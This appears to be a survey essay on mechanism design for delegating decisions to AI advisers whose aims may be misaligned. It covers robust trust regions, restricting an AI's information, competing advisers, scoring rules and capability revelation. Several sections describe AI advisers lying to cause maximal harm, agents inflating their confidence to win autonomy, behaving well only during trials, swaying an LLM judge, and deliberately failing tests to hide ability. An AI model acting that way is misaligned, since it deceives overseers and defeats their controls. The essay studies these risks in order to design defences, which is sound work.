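The owner could instead ask the head what θ is. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what an adviser can convey through cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Exact reports don't work, because the head would add 0.1 to each one if the owner believed them, and would add more if the owner subtracted 0.1. But vague reports can work. Suppose the head says "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The owner then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported range. If θ is exactly 0.3, the head wants to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both budgets, and so is indifferent between the two reports. At every other θ, the head prefers the honest report. The owner's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.0308.

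The head can't credibly be more precise than this. With a bias of b, honest reports can divide the scale into N ranges only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so two ranges need a bias below 1/4 and three need one below 1/12.

The owner could also let the head set the budget. The head then always spends θ + 0.1, even when that is more than 1, and the owner loses 0.1², or 0.01. Holmström (1984) studied delegation in which the principal limits the agent's choices. The best limit here is a budget cap of 0.9.

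| | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the head | 0.0833 |
| Ask the head, then decide | 0.0308 |
| Let the head decide | 0.0100 |
| Let the head decide, up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |

The owner does better to delegate than to ask for advice, because the head's bias does more damage by making the reports vague than by making the head overspend. If the head reports one of N ranges, the owner's expected loss from cheap talk is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where b is the head's bias. This is more than b², the expected loss from delegating, whenever N is at least 2. So in this model, whenever the head would honestly give informative advice, the owner should let the head decide instead of asking for that advice.

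The cap makes no difference when θ is below 0.8, because the head wants to spend less than 0.9. When θ is between 0.8 and 1, the best budget averages 0.9, so the capped budget is right on average, whereas a head without a cap would overspend every time. A minimum budget would not help because this head never underspends.

These results depend on the owner knowing the bias. If the bias were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss from full delegation would be 0.09, which is worse than ignoring the head. The cap of 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.063, but it would not restrain a head who wanted to spend too little. The model also leaves out payment for honest advice.

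### When the adviser may be hostile

An owner who takes advice from an AI system may not know which way it is biased, let alone by how much. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser who reports its evidence truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise might report anything. The decision-maker fixes a rule for responding to reports and judges the rule by its average payoff, assuming that a misaligned adviser does as much harm as it can.

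The best rule provably always has a trust region, a set of reports that the decision-maker takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the decision-maker acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on its boundary, choosing the one whose best action would do least badly if the original report were true. The decision-maker then combines that belief with their own evidence as usual.

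When there are only two possible outcomes, the trust region is a range of probabilities. Suppose a product will either succeed (1) or fail (0), with even odds, and the owner chooses a production level between 0 and 1. The owner's loss is the squared distance between the level and the outcome, so the best level is the probability of success. The adviser's evidence is equally likely to put that probability anywhere from 0 to 1. If the adviser is truthful with probability 0.8, the trust region runs from 0.33 to 0.67.

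| Owner's rule | Average loss, truthful adviser | Average loss, worst adviser | Average at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every report | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Believe every report | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.283 |
| Clip reports to 0.33–0.67 | 0.190 | 0.368 | 0.225 |

An owner who believed everything the adviser said would do worse than one who ignored the adviser, even though the adviser is truthful four times in five. Clipping makes the outcome slightly worse when the adviser is truthful, but halves the loss when it isn't.

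Clipping also follows from the laws of probability if a misaligned adviser is assumed to do as much harm as it can. A truthful adviser reports more than 0.67 in about 26 per cent of all cases, and the true probability of success in those cases averages 0.84. A misaligned adviser sends such reports when success is unlikely, which adds another 10 per cent of cases with an average true probability of 0.25. The average over both groups is 0.67, so an owner who hears "0.95" should act on 0.67. Reports inside the region need no discount, because a misaligned adviser does more harm by sending an extreme one.

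The trust region grows with α, but it excludes the most extreme reports unless the adviser is certain to be truthful. In this example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55 when α is 0.6, from 0.24 to 0.76 when α is 0.9, and from 0.08 to 0.92 when α is 0.99.

At α = 0.5 the region shrinks to a single point, the owner's original belief, and the advice is worthless. Suppose the adviser knows the outcome for certain. If it tells the truth half the time and says the opposite the other half, a report of "success" is equally likely whether the product will succeed or fail. If α is below 0.5, a misaligned adviser can make the advice worthless by lying only some of the time.

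The threshold is often higher when the decision-maker has only two options. In the original launch example, suppose the adviser knows which products are faulty. An owner who follows the advice earns 0.9 × 40 = 36 on average from a truthful adviser, and loses 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from one that recommends only the faulty products. Following the advice therefore beats never launching only if 36α is more than 100(1 − α), which means α must be above 100/136, or 73.5 per cent. In general the threshold is

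max(L, G)/(L + G),

where G is the average gain from acting when the adviser's evidence favours it, and L is the average loss from acting when the evidence is against it. Above the threshold the owner should follow every recommendation, and below it the owner should follow none. The threshold is lowest, at one half, when G and L are equal.

When there are more possible answers, a less trustworthy adviser can still be useful. Suppose a faulty part came from one of four equally likely suppliers, and the firm can replace only one. An adviser who knows which supplier is at fault names it with probability α = 0.4 and otherwise may name anyone. Replacing the named supplier is right at least 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a guess. The advice becomes worthless only when α is 1/4 or less, because a misaligned adviser can then choose its false answers so that each supplier is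 equally likely to be named, whichever is at fault. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, the threshold can be as low as 1/N if the decision-maker has enough options to make use of any information.

The paper suggests applying the rule to an AI system that estimates the chance that a scan shows cancer. A hospital would use moderate estimates as they are and treat a near-certain one as strong evidence that still needs confirming, for example with a follow-up test. The test is a practical suggestion and isn't part of the model, in which the decision-maker can't verify anything.

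The hardest quantity to estimate in practice is α, the probability that the adviser is truthful in this decision. A good record on small decisions may reveal little about α if a misaligned adviser lies only on large ones. The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows how good the adviser's evidence is. A rule designed for the worst adviser is too cautious for one like the product head, whose bias is small and always in the same direction.

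### Limiting what an AI can see and do

Dworczak and Smolin take the adviser's evidence as given, but a decision-maker can often control what an AI system sees. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses this control together with limits on what the AI does. In its model, a designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it fails, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows the success rate in each group but not which patients in the group will benefit. The AI may be able to identify those who will, and it will use that ability either to help the designer or to do as much harm as possible.

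In a group of 100 patients with a success rate of 80 per cent, treating everyone helps 80 and harms 20, which is worth 0.6 per patient for certain. The designer can instead tell the AI to choose 80 patients to treat. An aligned AI picks the 80 who would benefit, which is worth 0.8. A misaligned AI picks only 60 who would benefit and the 20 who would be harmed, which is worth 0.4.

Fixing the number of treatments is already a strong safeguard. If the AI could treat any number of patients, a misaligned one would treat only the 20 whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −0.2. The quota raises this worst-case payoff to 0.4 without lowering the payoff from an aligned AI.

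But changing the quota can't improve the trade-off between risk and reward. If the AI chooses 90 patients instead of 80, the payoff lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best available pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs as a frontier. When the AI's information is unrestricted, the frontier is a straight line along which every gain in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore treat everyone and not use the AI.

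Limiting the AI's inputs can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Consider 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit from treatment. The designer's default is to treat nobody, since most would be harmed. With unrestricted information and a quota of 400, the total payoff lies between −400 and +400. Suppose the designer instead cuts the quota to 150 and gives the AI only information that may identify some patients who are certain to benefit but can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of success. An aligned AI now gains 150. A misaligned AI can at worst treat 150 patients of whom 50 benefit and 100 don't, a loss of 50. The possible gain is smaller than before, but it is now three times the possible loss.

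The limit applies to only one kind of information. When the default is to treat nobody, a misaligned AI does harm by picking patients the treatment will hurt, so the designer should restrict information that identifies them. Information that identifies patients certain to benefit is useful only to an aligned AI. In a group where most patients benefit, the default is instead to treat everyone, and the AI picks whom to leave out. The designer should then let it identify clear cases of harm but limit how surely it can identify patients who will benefit. In the group with an 80 per cent success rate, suppose no available information can raise a patient's chance of success above 90 per cent. The AI then leaves out about 11 patients in 100, and the payoff lies between 0.51 and 0.71, a possible loss of 0.09 or gain of 0.11 compared with treating everyone.

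A designer who worries about the worst case should first hand over the groups with success rates closest to one half. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. The table adds figures calculated from their model.

| Age | Success rate | Most best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 9 | 0.90 |
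| 40–75 | 70% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.56 |

A misaligned AI can do only a little net harm in the youngest group if its information is poor, because almost half of the patients it treats will benefit anyway. In the oldest group, the designer can't stop the AI from treating patients with a 90 per cent chance of harm, since that is the group's average. The ratios in the third column are limits. The designer approaches them by restricting the AI's information so tightly that both the gain and the loss become very small.

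If success and failure have unequal stakes, the cut-off moves from one half to the success rate at which the designer would be indifferent between acting and not acting. But Fudenberg and Liang leave out groups with a success rate between one half and the new cut-off. The launch falls in this range, because 90 per cent of products are sound and the cut-off is 96.2 per cent.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) presents an earlier version of the model, without quotas. The AI reports how patients' attributes relate to the success of treatment, and the designer treats everyone whose reported chance of success is at least one half. Suppose treatment would help 40 per cent of patients and harm the rest, and one attribute perfectly separates the two groups. A misaligned AI could report that treatment would help two thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller. That matches the known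 average of 40 per cent, so the designer couldn't detect the lie and would treat the 60 per cent whom treatment harms. A quota of 40 per cent would have limited the harm to 40 per cent of patients.

Both versions assume that the AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and that the designer never learns from the results. The 2026 version also assumes that the designer can guarantee how informative the inputs are without knowing how they relate to success. That seems hard with scans or clinical notes, in which a capable AI might find patterns nobody expected.

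### A delegate who is good enough

People regularly delegate to experts whose aims differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge fees the client would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI whose aims differ from the user's can also be worth using. Their decision-maker assigns probabilities to what the delegate believes and wants, rather than preparing for the worst case, and delegates if the expected result is better than deciding alone.

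Two examples illustrate this with a principal who must decide whether to open a box. In the first, the box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. In the second, it is equally likely to hold −400, 25, 100 or 225. The expert sees one amount that is not in the box. In the first example, the misaligned expert is equally likely to overvalue opening by 4 or undervalue it by 3. In the second, the misaligned expert cares about the square root of each gain or loss instead of the amount itself. The table shows the principal's average result before any fee.

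| | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 2.00 | 0 |
| Expert with the principal's aims | 2.33 | 29.2 |
| Misaligned expert | 1.92 | 22.9 |

In the first example, the expert's knowledge adds 0.33 and misalignment subtracts 0.42, so the principal should decide alone. In the second example, the principal would never open the box without help, and the expert is worth having despite the misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the expert is still worth having at a fee of 50, but this is inconsistent with their own list of outcomes. With the fee deducted whenever the expert opens the box, the principal loses about 2 on average and would do better to leave it shut.

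An expert may also have access to better options. In a third example, the expert has the principal's aims and no extra knowledge but can reach two boxes that the principal can't. The average result rises from 0.67 to 1.9 per box, so the principal could pay a fee of up to about 1.2 and still gain. Wider access can also do harm if it lets an AI system take dangerous actions that its principal couldn't.

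The condition for delegating every possible decision is much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should do this only if the principal would come to agree with the delegate's preferences on learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants. If they would still disagree about some pair of options, the principal shouldn't delegate a choice between just those two. The proof assumes that the principal might face a choice between any two options, so it doesn't apply to a delegate with a narrow job. The product head is a reasonable delegate for the marketing budget but a bad one for launches, because the head would approve a launch whatever the chance of a fault.

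The argument relies on the principal having sensible probabilities for the delegate's aims and for the decisions that will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn these by delegating and observing the results, but they accept that this is less useful when the stakes are high. In their model, delegates also don't try to look more aligned than they are.

### Setting advisers against each other

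A principal who has only misaligned advisers may be able to do well by consulting several of them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who can consult several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out on average.

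In one version of their model, each adviser commits in advance to a way of responding, much as a developer does by releasing a fixed AI model. The user works out how well each adviser would serve them and consults only the best one. The advisers care about what the user finally does and gain nothing from being chosen.

To see what competition adds, suppose first that the product head is the firm's only adviser. The head knows which products are faulty, and gains 10 from a sound launch and 5 from a faulty one. The head does best by committing to recommend every sound product and 36 per cent of the faulty ones. A recommended product then has a 1 in 26 chance of being faulty, which is just low enough for the owner to launch it. On average, the owner earns 36 from sound launches and loses 36 from faulty ones, and so gains nothing from the advice.

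The owner could also consult the support team, which loses 50 whenever the firm launches a faulty product and is unaffected by sound ones. It isn't aligned with the firm either, since it would be just as happy if the firm never launched anything. But it would rather tell the owner the whole truth than let the head's faulty products through, and the head would rather tell the truth than let the support team block every launch. In the only stable outcome, the owner launches all the sound products and none of the faulty ones, which earns 36 on average, as much as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

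This works because the firm's utility is a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities. Four times the head's utility plus 20.4 times the support team's comes to 40 for a sound launch and −1,000 for a faulty one. Collina and colleagues state the general condition as

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state of the world y. Here u is the user's utility, the Uᵢ are the advisers' utilities, the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. They prove that in every equilibrium, the user's average utility is then within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.

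The proof starts from the assumption that the user is doing worse than this. Any adviser could then win the user over by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. In an equilibrium no adviser wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one an aligned adviser would produce. The weighted average of their utilities must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, so the user loses at most 2ε.

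They reach a similar result for a user who consults every adviser before each decision, provided a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the user exactly which action is best.

Competition between advisers doesn't help if they share a bias. Two product heads on the same bonus would both recommend 36 per cent of the faulty products. Either could attract the owner by being more honest, but would earn less. A fee for being consulted might change this, though paying for honest advice raises its own difficulties. AI advisers may also share a bias. If they all tend to avoid giving unwelcome answers, as the models Wang and colleagues tested did, no weighted average of their advice would remove that tendency.

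Collina and colleagues tested how closely a weighted average of misaligned raters can match a user. They varied the wording of a prompt to create 100 AI raters and had them judge 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single rater. On film ratings, where the target was the average human score, the reduction was about 71 per cent. Weighting all the raters equally worked poorly, and on films it was worse than using the best single rater. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, but the researchers needed the user's own ratings to find good ones. The user in the moral scenarios was also a language model with a similar prompt, which probably made it easier to match than a person would be.

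These tests check the condition on utilities, not whether real advisers would compete as the theory predicts. Collina and colleagues also simulated a simple version of the competition, in which the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. The simulated advisers couldn't collude, and the user knew how each of them would behave. A firm choosing between AI products would have to infer from trials how each product would behave, and an adviser that behaves well only during trials would break the commitment that the result depends on.

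## Can rewards make advisers and members report truthfully?

An owner can pay advisers according to how their advice turns out, but sees only the result of the action taken. If the firm cancels a launch on the product head's advice, nobody learns whether the product would have failed.

Honest forecasts are easy to pay for when the forecaster can't influence the event. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, charges (r − y)², where r is the reported chance of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the owner uses this score to pay the product head, who must recommend launching or cancelling and forecast the chance that the firm will lose money. If the chance of a fault is 0.02, the launch is worth 19.2 on average, but even an honest forecast costs the head 0.0196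 on average. If the firm cancels, it can't lose money, so the head can forecast 0 and pay nothing. The head will therefore advise cancelling. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, trace this failure to the principal's ability to observe the outcome of only one action.

### Selling the adviser a share

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) worked out which payments lead an adviser to recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. In their model, the principal always follows the recommendation, observes the result and pays the adviser by a formula fixed in advance.

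They prove that such a formula can reward an adviser's accuracy only about the recommended action's average utility. Suppose two actions are equally good on average, but an honest forecast of one earns more because its outcome is easier to predict. The adviser would then still recommend the predictable action if the other became very slightly better. An honest adviser's pay can therefore depend only on how good the action is on average. The principal can still use an ordinary scoring rule for facts that the recommendation doesn't affect, such as the result of a test the principal has already run.

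They also prove that the payment must be a straight-line function of the principal's result and can never fall as the result improves. This amounts to giving or selling the adviser a share. If m is the adviser's forecast of the average result and y is the actual result, one such rule pays

k(my − m²/2),

where k sets the scale. The adviser in effect buys a fraction km of the result for km²/2. If the true average is μ, the expected payment is k(mμ − m²/2), which is greatest when m = μ and then equals kμ²/2. Since that amount grows with μ, the adviser also does best to recommend the best action. (This version assumes that μ isn't negative, which holds for the best action here because the firm can always cancel.)

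With k = 1/1,000 and a fault chance of 0.02, an honest adviser reports 19.2 and buys 1.92 per cent of the launch for 0.18. The adviser gains 0.58 if the product is sound, loses 19.4 if it is faulty, and gains 0.18 on average. An adviser who claimed 40 would buy 4 per cent for 0.80 and lose 0.03 on average.

An adviser who can't afford such losses needs a fixed fee as well. The largest possible loss here is 40.8, more than a sound launch earns. A smaller k reduces the fee, but a tiny share won't outweigh the adviser's other interests in the decision. A product head who kept the original bonus and also received 5 per cent of the result would favour launching at any fault chance below 21 per cent. Even with 100 per cent of the result, the head would favour launching at any chance below 4.8 per cent, which is above the firm's limit of 3.8. The owner could abolish the bonus, but not an outside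 interest such as prestige in the trade. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed scoring rules for advisers with a direct interest in the decision. The principal needs some idea of the size of such an interest to offset it.

With several advisers, the restrictions largely remain. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no adviser may profit when the project fails, which rules out betting against the firm. The principal also cannot pay advisers according to how much they change its mind. It must pay the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same average result, even if one overturns the plan and the other leaves it unchanged. The principal can instead pay in advance for how useful an adviser's information is likely to be. These results apply when any adviser might hold information that changes the decision. If one adviser's recommendation is certain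 to be final, the principal can safely pay another for an accurate forecast of it.

### Buying a fuller forecast

A principal who wants honest forecasts for every action can choose among them at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme by Chen, Kash and colleagues in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and the principal divides the adviser's score by the chance of the action chosen. The adviser's expected score is then the same as if the principal had tried every action. But if the owner launches 1 per cent of the products that should be cancelled, the scores for those launches are multiplied by 100. The owner must also go through with launches that look bad, at an average loss of 64 each when the chance of a fault is 0.1.

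*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids randomising by making advisers compete. Suppose each of two advisers earns their own score minus the other's. If both forecast honestly, each earns zero whether the firm launches or cancels, so neither gains by steering the firm towards the more predictable action. The principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. An adviser who understates the prospects of a good launch therefore can't stop it if the other is honest, and one who overstates the prospects of a bad launch scores lower than a more accurate rival. Hudson proves that the principal chooses the best action in every equilibrium. The proof compares all forecasts with one set of true beliefs, so it doesn't directly cover advisers who know different things.

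### When confidence earns autonomy

Forecasts can also earn an AI agent permission to act. For example, a coding agent that reports 92 per cent confidence in a change may be allowed to make it without asking. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give such an agent the payoff

w_C S(r, p) + w_A q(r) R.

Here p is the agent's true chance of success, which only the agent knows, and r is the confidence it reports. S is a proper score, q(r) is the chance that the principal approves, and R is the reward for doing the task. The weights w_C and w_A set the importance of accuracy and autonomy.

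Suppose the principal approves any task with a reported confidence r of at least 0.9, and the agent's true chance of success p is 0.7. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the agent's expected payoff by w_C(0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04w_C, but approval adds w_A R. The agent therefore exaggerates whenever w_A R exceeds 0.04w_C. If the probability of approval q(r) instead rises gradually with r, the agent exaggerates by about w_A R q′(p)/(2w_C), so even a small reward for autonomy slightly distorts the report.

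The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without permission. If the most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold, an honest report leads to a refusal. The agent then has to accept the refusal, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a safer and less useful action. The trilemma follows almost directly from the definitions, and a principal with a sensible threshold wouldn't want the agent to act alone on those tasks anyway. The condition for exaggeration is more useful in practice, because it shows how large a reward for autonomy the principal can offer before the agent starts to exaggerate.

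A principal who knows the agent's incentives can make the right decisions even from false reports. Suppose the principal wants to approve tasks with at least a 0.8 chance of success, and w_A R/w_C is 0.01. The agent will exaggerate by at most √0.01 = 0.1. If the principal sets the threshold at 0.9, the agent reports 0.9 for every task between 0.8 and 0.9 and tells the truth about the rest, so the principal approves exactly the tasks it wants. This method works only if the reward is the same for every task, and it fails if autonomy is worth too much. With a ratio of 0.09, the agent would claim certainty for any task with at least a 0.7 chance of success, and no threshold could separate good tasks from bad.

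Audits find exaggeration slowly. About 600 tasks are enough to distinguish a claimed success rate of 0.9 from a true rate of 0.8, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. Halving the exaggeration quadruples that number. An agent can also pass a standard calibration check without telling the principal which tasks are more likely to succeed. If half its tasks have a 0.95 chance of success and half have 0.85, it can report 0.9 every time and be right on average.

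Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up autonomy on the hard tasks. The principal can bind the agent to report honestly and pass those tasks to a competent person or system. They assume someone can enforce this commitment, since the agent would often gain by breaking it. Alternatively, a separate critic can report the confidence and earn a reward only for accuracy. The critic has no reason to exaggerate, but it needs to know as much about the task as the agent does, and the tasks it vetoes don't get done.

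They also ran an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, on 100 questions about arithmetic, facts and code. The model produced up to 32 answers per question, and a program selected the one with the highest payoff. Confidence was the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer. When the payoff rewarded only accurate confidence, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier error compared with taking the first. Adding the largest bonus for clearing the threshold raised the error by 41 per cent. On questions that the model answered correctly less than 70 per cent of the time, 65.8 per cent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, just above the threshold, compared with 18.6 per cent without selection.

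The results were similar for two other small models. But the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection formula, and the program, which had the correct answers, did all the optimising. The experiment shows that selecting for this payoff favours inflated confidence, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the payoff would learn to exaggerate.

### When the adviser can sway the judge

Scoring rules assume that the adviser can't influence the record of what happened. This assumption is doubtful if a language model judges whether the advice was good after reading the adviser's report. Della Penna (2026) calculates how much of this influence a payment scheme can tolerate in *Beyond Self-Resolution*.

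Call the judge's verdict the label. Let γ be what an adviser loses on average by lying when the label is independent of their report, and D the most they could gain by swaying the decision itself. Let L be how much their pay can vary with the label, and ε the furthest that their report can shift the label's probabilities. Honest advice remains best if

γ > D + 2Lε.

The factor of 2 covers both an adviser who manipulates the label and one who panders to a judge's existing bias.

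Suppose lying would cost an adviser 3 (γ = 3), pay varies by up to 10 (L = 10), and the report can shift the chance of a favourable label by 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1). Then 2Lε is 2, and the adviser stays honest if their interest in the decision is worth less than 1. Doubling the pay doubles both γ and L, which raises that limit to 2. But if the report can shift the label by 20 points, 2Lε is 4, which is more than γ. Higher pay doesn't help then, because it increases the reward for manipulation in the same proportion as the reward for honesty.

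Della Penna proposes letting an adviser's report influence the decision but not the label used to reward the adviser. The label can come from hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports. Alternatively, the judge can base the label on a stand-in report drawn at random from a distribution fixed in advance. The resulting label is at most twice as far from the original label as the closest label that the adviser cannot influence.

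Basing a randomly chosen share of payments on an independent label also helps. If the principal does this for 30 per cent of payments, an ε of 0.2 falls to 0.14 and 2Lε falls to 2.8, just below γ. The work is theoretical, and a firm would have to estimate ε for its own judge. Della Penna argues that testing the judge from outside can't establish that ε is small when many labels are possible, so he recommends building the judge with a mathematical limit on how much any one report can affect it.

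Separating the label from the report doesn't stop advisers from favouring predictable actions. The principal still needs a scheme, such as selling shares, that makes honesty worthwhile when the label is independent.

### Members who disagree about a shared decision

Members of an organisation may agree on the facts and still want different decisions. Suppose a firm is considering a safety check that is worth −30 to Sales, +20 to Legal and +25 to Operations. The total is +15, so the firm should adopt the check. But if the firm asks each department for its value and adds up the answers, Sales can block the check by reporting −100.

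The pivotal mechanism, one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, removes the reason to exaggerate. The firm adopts the check if the reported values add up to more than zero. A department whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs the others.

| | Value of the check | Total for the other two | Payment | Value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −30 | +45 | 0 | −30 |
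| Legal | +20 | −5 | 5 | +15 |
| Operations | +25 | −10 | 10 | +15 |

Without Legal, the other two departments would reject the check, because it costs them 5 in total. Legal therefore pays 5. By the same reasoning, Operations pays 10. Sales doesn't change the decision and pays nothing.

No single department can gain by lying. Legal pays 5 whether it claims 20 or 200, and if it claimed less than 5, the check it wants would be rejected. Sales could block the check by claiming −50, but it would pay 45, the amount the others would lose, to avoid a loss of only 30.

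The firm collects 15, which has to go to someone outside the three departments. If the departments shared it equally, Legal would get back 5. But Legal could claim that the check was worth 6, which would still be enough for the firm to adopt it. Operations would then pay 24, and Legal's share would rise to 9.67. As in Holmström's theorem about teams, honest behaviour depends on an outsider who keeps what's left over. Headquarters can be that outsider, though it then profits when departments disagree.

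Departments can also collude. If Legal and Operations both claimed 50, neither claim alone would change the decision, so neither department would pay. They could do this even if the check were really worth only 5 to each of them, gaining 10 in total while Sales lost 30.

The mechanism also works only if members care about the money and can afford to pay it. A department with no spare budget can't back its claim with money, and Sales loses 30 without compensation. The argument for honesty also assumes that each department knows what the check is worth to it. If Operations is hiding a fault that would change the check's value to Legal and Sales, these payments give Operations no general reason to reveal the fault.

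### Inferring preferences from investments

A manager can sometimes learn what departments want by observing what they do. *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management* (Alpcan, 2018) applies this idea to security spending. When departments share computer systems, one department's security partly protects the others, so departments left to themselves invest too little.

Suppose two departments each pay 3 for a unit of security, and each unit protects the other department half as well as the one that buys it. Without a subsidy, each department stops buying when another unit is worth 3 to itself, though that unit would also be worth 1.5 to the other. With a subsidy of 1 per unit, each buys until another unit is worth 2 to itself and 1 to the other, which together equal the cost. The manager can work out this subsidy without asking the departments what security is worth to them. A department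 that receives a subsidy of s per unit and stops buying must value the next unit at 3 − s, so the subsidy equals the benefit to the other department when s = ½(3 − s), which gives s = 1.

Alpcan's mechanism divides a fixed budget for subsidies among many units of an organisation. The manager observes their investments, adjusts the subsidies, and repeats this until the investments settle. To maximise the units' total benefit, the manager also has to know each unit's costs and how much the units protect each other. For a joint project, the manager only has to estimate how much more each unit's investment would add to it.

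He argues that no unit gains by misrepresenting its preferences, because investing any other amount would raise its costs at that step. But he considers only one step at a time. A unit that invests less than it wants can keep total spending down, which gives the manager less reason to cut subsidy rates in later rounds. A patient unit might therefore accept a small loss now for a better rate later.

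In Alpcan's hypothetical example, six business units share a subsidy budget of 3, and a joint security project succeeds if its score exceeds 2.5. The manager gives higher subsidy rates to the units that contribute most to the project. Alpcan reports that the subsidies bring the score above 2.5, but his own equations and numbers give a score of about 0.5 without subsidies and 1.2 with them. The subsidies more than double the score, but the project still fails.

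### What is possible without payments

Without payments, far fewer rules can make members report truthfully. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that choose one of three or more options from members' rankings, without using chance. If every ranking is allowed and every option can win, the only rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one member's favourite always wins.

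Suppose three departments vote on whether the firm runs a full safety check, a light check or none, and a tie means no check. Sales prefers none, then light, then full. Operations prefers light, then full, then none. Legal prefers full, then light, then none. If each votes for its favourite, the vote is tied and the firm runs no check, which Legal likes least. Legal does better by voting for the light check, which then wins by two votes to one.

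The theorem doesn't apply if some rankings can be ruled out. Here the options lie on a line from none to full, and on each side of its favourite, a department prefers the options closer to it. If the firm chooses the middle one of the three favourites, which is the light check, no department can gain by misreporting. The theorem also doesn't cover decisions between two options, where an ordinary majority vote can't be manipulated.

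Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the same problem for an AI system whose decisions affect many people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of what the system does. A single list of numbers, called the system's impact, then summarises all of its decisions, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers.

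They call a mechanism strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. They prove that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each person their favourite item from a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what the others report. The pivotal mechanism has the same form, but the items on the menu have prices. Given the others' reports, Legal in effect chooses between paying 5 for the check and paying nothing to go without it.

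It is hard to find one system that is everyone's favourite from their own menu. Nobody has an explicit list of all the mechanisms that achieve this, even for the older problem of choosing a lottery over a few options. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two kinds that do, and both also choose the best impact for everyone when all members agree. One holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face and counts only which side people favour. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A single trained model can have the same expected impact as that random draw, so the developer doesn't need to build one model per person.

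These mechanisms are hard to manipulate partly because their outcomes don't depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose the safety check were worth −60 to Sales instead of −30. Adopting it would then lose the firm 15 in total, but a majority vote would still adopt it, and a random dictatorship would adopt it two times in three. The pivotal mechanism would reject it and charge Sales 45.

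## What can a mechanism guarantee when an AI agent's aims and abilities are both unknown?

An employer usually knows roughly what a new product head can do. Developers find out what an AI system can do by testing it, but they can't be sure that it performed as well as it could. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to design mechanisms that lead AI agents to reveal their capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues set out a general theory of such mechanisms in September 2026, in a paper they call preliminary.

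### An agent can hide ability but not fake it

In this framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will later receive. Only the agent knows its type. The designer commits in advance to a mechanism that turns the agent's report of its type into a recommended plan and a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity prohibits an action, so the theory covers permissions as well as training scores. After reporting, the agent privately learns something about the state of the world and then acts.

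The agent's report can be a statement, a test score or a record of good behaviour in a trial, because any of these can change how the designer treats the agent later. An agent can deliberately fail a test but can't pass one that is beyond its abilities, so the model lets one type pose as another only if it can pass every test that the other can. Green and Laffont introduced one-sided evidence of this kind into mechanism design in 1986. Two types that differ only in what they want can each pose as the other, because ability tests can't separate them.

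### Lying and then disobeying

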